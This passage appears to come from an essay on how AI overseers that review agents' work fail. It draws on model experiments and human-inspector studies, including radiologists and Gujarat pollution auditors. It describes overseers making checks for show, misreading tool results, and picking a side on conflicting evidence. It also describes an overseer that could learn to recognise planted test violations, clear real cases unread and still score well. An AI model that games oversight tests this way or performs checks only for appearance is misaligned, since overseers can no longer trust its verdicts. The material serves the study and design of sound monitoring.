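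The agents reacted more to a suspicious claim about a missing record than to the missing record itself. When the requester said that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted on the request in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases, compared with 20 to 23 without the claim. An overseer with the same tendency might react to a dubious assurance in an agent's report but overlook a missing log that nobody mentioned.

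### Counting tools and misreading them

Changing the results an investigator receives can reveal how it combines evidence. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) gave small open models the outputs of four programs that classify network traffic as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. Zhang then replaced the outputs of one, two or three programs with the same wrong label. The models could abstain, but abstaining counted as an error.

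With no corrupted tools, Qwen2.5-7B was right every time and Llama-3.1-8B 97% of the time. One corrupted tool lowered accuracy to 64–72% for Qwen and 50–54% for Llama, mostly because the models abstained. With three corrupted tools, both models' accuracy fell to 8% or less, and they adopted the false label in about 40 to 50% of cases. They cited the number of tools that agreed in 95% of their explanations for adopting it. When they abstained on corrupted evidence, they cited disagreement in 94% of their explanations, even if three of the four tools agreed.

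These models used the results, so their checks were not for show. But an overseer that counts how many tools agree would be overconfident whenever its checks overlap, as in Wald's test.

Zhang also added a check that compared the traffic with known examples and that the corrupted tools couldn't influence. In one version of the system, the models still adopted the false label in 307 cases. The check supported the right answer in all 307, but 88% of the explanations cited it as support for the wrong one. A later version stated the check's result in plain words, such as "supports DoS" (a type of attack), and made the model repeat it before ruling. The models then adopted a false label only twice. Zhang treats this as a hypothesis, because the new wording was a response to failures in the test data, but it suggests that the models had misread the check rather than ignored it.

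### Judges that see the conflict and pick a side

Other judges read the evidence correctly and still give a verdict that doesn't fit it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models claims with a fixed set of evidence and let them answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". On 150 claims labelled "conflicting", Mistral Small 4 picked one side 21.3% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 29.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b 48.0%. On 35 claims labelled "not enough evidence", the models picked a side 9 to 29% of the time.

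The instructions had strongly encouraged the verdict "conflicting", with detailed conditions and three worked examples. When Xu only named the four options, the models picked a side on 59 to 64% of the conflicting claims. Independent reviewers have not confirmed the dataset's labels, so some of these verdicts may be defensible.

Xu then showed each model the same evidence in a new conversation, without its verdict, and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Each time, they quoted passages from both sides. On claims where they had correctly picked a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. For the other two models, the question failed a validity test that Xu had set in advance. Because the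 question directs attention to conflict, these answers don't prove that the models had noticed it when they gave their verdicts.

In another condition, however, the models listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed opposing evidence in 18 of the 27 cases where it picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33. More searching wouldn't correct these verdicts, because the models had already listed the evidence they needed.

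For an overseer, "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" would be reasons to investigate further or pass the case to a human. One possible reason models avoid these answers, according to Xu, is that common training and testing methods give no more credit for admitting doubt than for a wrong answer. A model that learned to guess under such a rule might keep guessing when "conflicting" is the right answer. Xu did not test this explanation, and studying finished models alone cannot settle it.

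### When an unchanged verdict is not a sign of show

A check that leaves the verdict unchanged is not necessarily for show. In the running case, the ideal overseer follows the two-check plan and makes 1,135 checks in 1,000 reviews. A first check never changes a forced verdict, because "clear" is the better answer even after a warning. Only a second warning changes it, and that happens 41.5 times, so more than 96% of the checks leave the verdict as it was. That share is higher than the 78.3% in the image experiments, yet the plan raises accuracy.

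The direction of the changes is more informative. In the two-check plan, 32 changes correct a wrong verdict and 9.5 make a correct one wrong, a ratio of more than three to one, compared with 1.2 to one in the image experiments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their training labels may mark calls as useless when their benefit is delayed. The first check poses the same problem here.

A test should measure whether a different result would have changed anything, including the rest of the investigation. Suppose an experimenter replaces a clean first result with a warning in an honest run. The ideal overseer then always makes a second check, but that check gives another warning only 10% of the time. A test based only on the final verdict would find no effect in nine cases out of ten. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) avoids this mistake in document searches by deleting one of ten search results, replaying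 everything from that step, and recording what the agent does differently. According to its full title, a document's usefulness on its own does not predict its effect on a multi-step search.

Anyone can defend a useless check by saying it might have mattered. An experimenter can test that defence by altering the check's result in a way that ought to matter. If the overseer behaves the same way, the defence fails. One case isn't enough to show this, because the overseer may have other evidence for the same verdict, and a model may give different verdicts on identical runs by chance. The experimenter needs many cases, repeated runs with nothing changed, and a control in which the altered result is irrelevant.

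More checking can also barely change decisions. When Lin and colleagues added irrelevant records to cases with missing evidence, their agents made about one more information request per case, with no clear change in how often they acted. The extra requests would make the log look more careful. But with about 43 cases per agent, the experiment could have missed a modest change in how often they acted.

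### Telling show from habit and poor reading

An overseer's checks can fail to influence its verdict for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. Misreading is the easiest to test for. If the experimenter states a result in plain words and the verdict starts to reflect it, the overseer had misread the original. If a copy of the overseer interprets the result correctly but the verdict still doesn't reflect it, the overseer is failing to use what it has read. Agents that keep querying a source they have judged useless have this second problem.

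Habit and reward are harder to tell apart as causes, because both produce an overseer that makes checks and ignores the results. A model may write code that reloads an unchanged image because it imitates examples in which every answer followed a tool call, or because it was given a bonus for tool use. The decisive test is to train copies of one model with and without the bonus and count the checks in each that fail the swap test. If the bonus raises the number, rewarding visible effort is leading the model to make checks for show.

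With a finished model, a developer could instead vary what the overseer is told about its audience. Some runs would begin with a notice that a supervisor will read the whole log, and others with a notice that the supervisor will see only the verdict. If ineffective checks were more common under the first notice, the overseer would be adapting its log to its reader. If they were equally common under both, they could still come from a habit that an earlier bonus had trained. None of these studies made either comparison. They give good evidence that some models make many checks with little effect, but no evidence that the models make them to look thorough.

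## Evidence from human inspectors

AI experiments offer little evidence on how hard an overseer looks when violations are rare, or when only its reward changes. Human inspectors have worked under both conditions. Psychologists have varied how often people find what they are looking for, and economists have changed how real auditors are chosen and paid.

### Missing what is rare

Wolfe and colleagues began this line of research in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Observers could study each image for as long as they liked before deciding whether it contained a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

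People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), studied players who looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The players spotted 92% of items of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This fits the prediction of rational inattention that people may ignore a rare category while they search for common ones.

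### Quitting early or demanding more proof

An observer may miss a target by ending the search before reaching it, or by looking straight at it and deciding that the evidence is too weak. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that the rarity of targets affects both kinds of miss. When 98% of the bags in a simulated search contained a target, false alarms rose and observers took much longer to declare a bag clean. In another experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a wave over 1,000 trials, and both the observers' threshold for reporting a target and the time they took to answer "no target" followed it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer, which also suggests that they quit earlier.

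*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers were much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. These measures don't fully separate reluctance to report a target from less thorough searching, because an observer who looks at fewer objects will also make fewer reports, both correct and false.

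The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies where observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that such feedback keeps confirming that "no target" was the right answer. An overseer trained on its verdicts gets the same kind of feedback after every case. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 1.86, and it comes from comparing different studies. Shifts were also larger in smaller studies, which may mean that the published effects are too large overall. But Caruso and colleagues also describe work by Lyu and colleagues that compared the two conditions directly, with novices and experts looking for cancerous blood cells. When these cells were rare, both groups were more reluctant to report them if they received feedback, but not significantly more reluctant if they didn't.

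### The same cancers, read twice

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested 14 radiologists at a hospital during their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists' workload, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, so half of the cases they saw there had cancer.

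The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A stricter threshold may not explain the whole gap. In the standard model of signal detection, if a reader with the laboratory error rates became strict enough to cut false alarms to 20%, they would miss about 17% of the cancers, not 30%. A less thorough search could account for the rest, but so could chance, since each case had only one reading in the clinic. The clinic and the laboratory also differed in ways other than prevalence. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation was the cause, because they expect radiologists to try harder for patients who seem real.

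Whether the clinic's behaviour was a mistake depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. In 1,000 cases with a cancer rate of 1%, the clinic's error rates would produce about 69 fewer false alarms than the laboratory's and 1.8 more missed cancers. The laboratory's behaviour is therefore better only if a missed cancer is worse than about 39 false alarms. Most hospitals would probably agree that it is, but an accuracy reward would favour the clinic's behaviour.

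### Attempts at a cure

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including showing observers which parts of the image they hadn't looked at and making them wait before answering. Results on having two people search each image are mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. The bursts also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

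Becker and colleagues repeated the successful remedy with 102 students, who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials, which gave no feedback. Some students also did a block of 50 extra trials with feedback, half of them with a T. Others got 50 extra trials scattered among the ordinary ones, all with a T and feedback. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary trials by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed rare. The students also took about 8% longer to decide that no T was present.

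The benefit depended on which targets the experimenters inserted. When students searched for both a T and an O, and every inserted target was of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. In an eye-tracking version, where one kind was inserted four times as often as the other, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Whether or not targets were inserted, students looked at about 17 of the 24 items before correctly answering "no target". With inserted targets, they mainly looked in better places, and the share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. A last experiment suggested that the inserted targets worked by making students expect more targets, not through the feedback.

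*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets better when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. But how common a target was affected performance more than its reward did when the two conflicted. If models respond as people do, a principal may therefore need to raise the penalty for a miss by more than the theory for an ideal overseer implies.

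### Planting known violations

Airports already insert known targets into inspectors' work. Threat image projection adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports use it mainly to train screeners and to find weak ones, who may have to take remedial lessons.

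There is less evidence that inserting known cases helps screeners find real threats. Becker and colleagues think their results support this possibility. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

Planting violations would raise the base rate for an overseer in training. In the running case, 5% of reviews involve misconduct, and a single check has no value under an accuracy reward until that rate exceeds 11%. Adding 69 planted violations to every 1,000 real reviews would bring the rate just above 11%. The principal would also know the right verdict in each planted case. As with Wolfe's bursts, a higher rate would encourage the overseer to flag on weaker evidence. If all the planted violations were edited tests, Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the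 overseer might get no better at finding ready-made solutions that an agent had fetched.

The greater danger is that inspectors learn to recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible scenarios. Suppose an overseer can spot all 69 planted violations from a superficial sign, such as an odd timestamp. It could flag those, clear the other 1,000 reviews unread and miss all 50 real violations among them, yet still get 95% of its verdicts right and have a perfect record on the planted ones.

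Inspectors don't always recognize planted cases. No radiologist in Evans and colleagues' study reported noticing that a case had been inserted, but the researchers had invented names and records for every inserted case, and each radiologist saw only about eight of them in nine months. An AI overseer might see thousands in training, and the reward would reinforce its use of any sign that a case was planted. A developer could test for such signs by training a separate model to tell planted violations from real ones. If that model succeeded, the overseer could probably learn to do so too.

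### Paying auditors for accuracy

In the visual-search experiments, the observers had no stake in either answer. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did, because the factories they inspected chose and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the state regulator to change this. The trial covered 473 plants, and about half received a package of reforms:

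- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of taking the measurements. Plants outside the scheme paid about 24,000.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
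- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers re-measured a sample of the other plants to see how auditors behaved under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for 73% of plants, while the engineers found such readings at 19%. Some plants were far cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors often wrote down a passing number instead of measuring. Violations were too common for rarity to explain this, but auditors had little to gain by finding them.

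Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%, but auditors in the scheme still reported a suspicious number of particle readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the scheme. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the estimate drops to 0.11 when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the others had less reason to clean up. As in an inspection game, better detection deterred violations where the penalties were harsh.

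### Which part of the package worked

Each plant in the scheme received the whole package, so the trial can't establish what each part contributed. There is weaker evidence that accuracy pay added something. The pollution that auditors reported at these plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. But nobody randomised the timing of accuracy pay, and another change at the same time could have had the same effect.

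The evidence on back-checks alone is more tentative. Late in the trial, auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants outside the scheme, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

Some audit firms worked inside and outside the scheme simultaneously, and they reported more pollution at the plants inside it. The improvement therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest firms or from making auditors richer. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the scheme to depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could collect a higher fee without measuring anything. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks.

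### From people to trained models

Some causes of human error have no clear counterpart in a model. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If this is right, much of the human tendency to miss rare targets may not carry over to models. An overseer that starts each review with an empty context also isn't tired from reviewing a hundred clean cases. Its expectation that misconduct is rare has to come from training or instructions, so planted cases of misconduct would have to change its habits mainly during training.

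An AI overseer also can't take a bribe and has no career to protect. But a developer could give it the same conflict of interest the Gujarat auditors had by rewarding it when the team whose agent it reviews accepts its verdict. The overseer would then be rewarded for leniency, just as the auditors got repeat business for it.

Base rates and the reward for being right matter for both people and models. The human results fit the theory's prediction that inspectors flag less and search less thoroughly when what they are looking for is rare, but we can't predict an AI overseer's miss rate from those of students and radiologists.

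The Gujarat bonus may offer the most useful lesson for training because it depended on the accuracy of the auditor's measurements, not on whether the auditor had ruled correctly on a plant's compliance. An auditor who invented a reading could lose money even if the plant was clean. If a back-check of an overseer compared only verdicts, an overseer that cleared every run without reading it would agree with a perfect back-checker 95% of the time in the running case. A developer could instead require the overseer to record specific findings, such as which test files the agent had touched and which tests failed when rerun, and compare them with those of a second, more thorough investigation. An overseer that hadn't looked would then often record wrong findings even for clean runs, so checking would earn reward even when misconduct was rare. The findings would have to be relevant to the verdict,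 or the overseer would learn to record irrelevant facts just to earn the reward.
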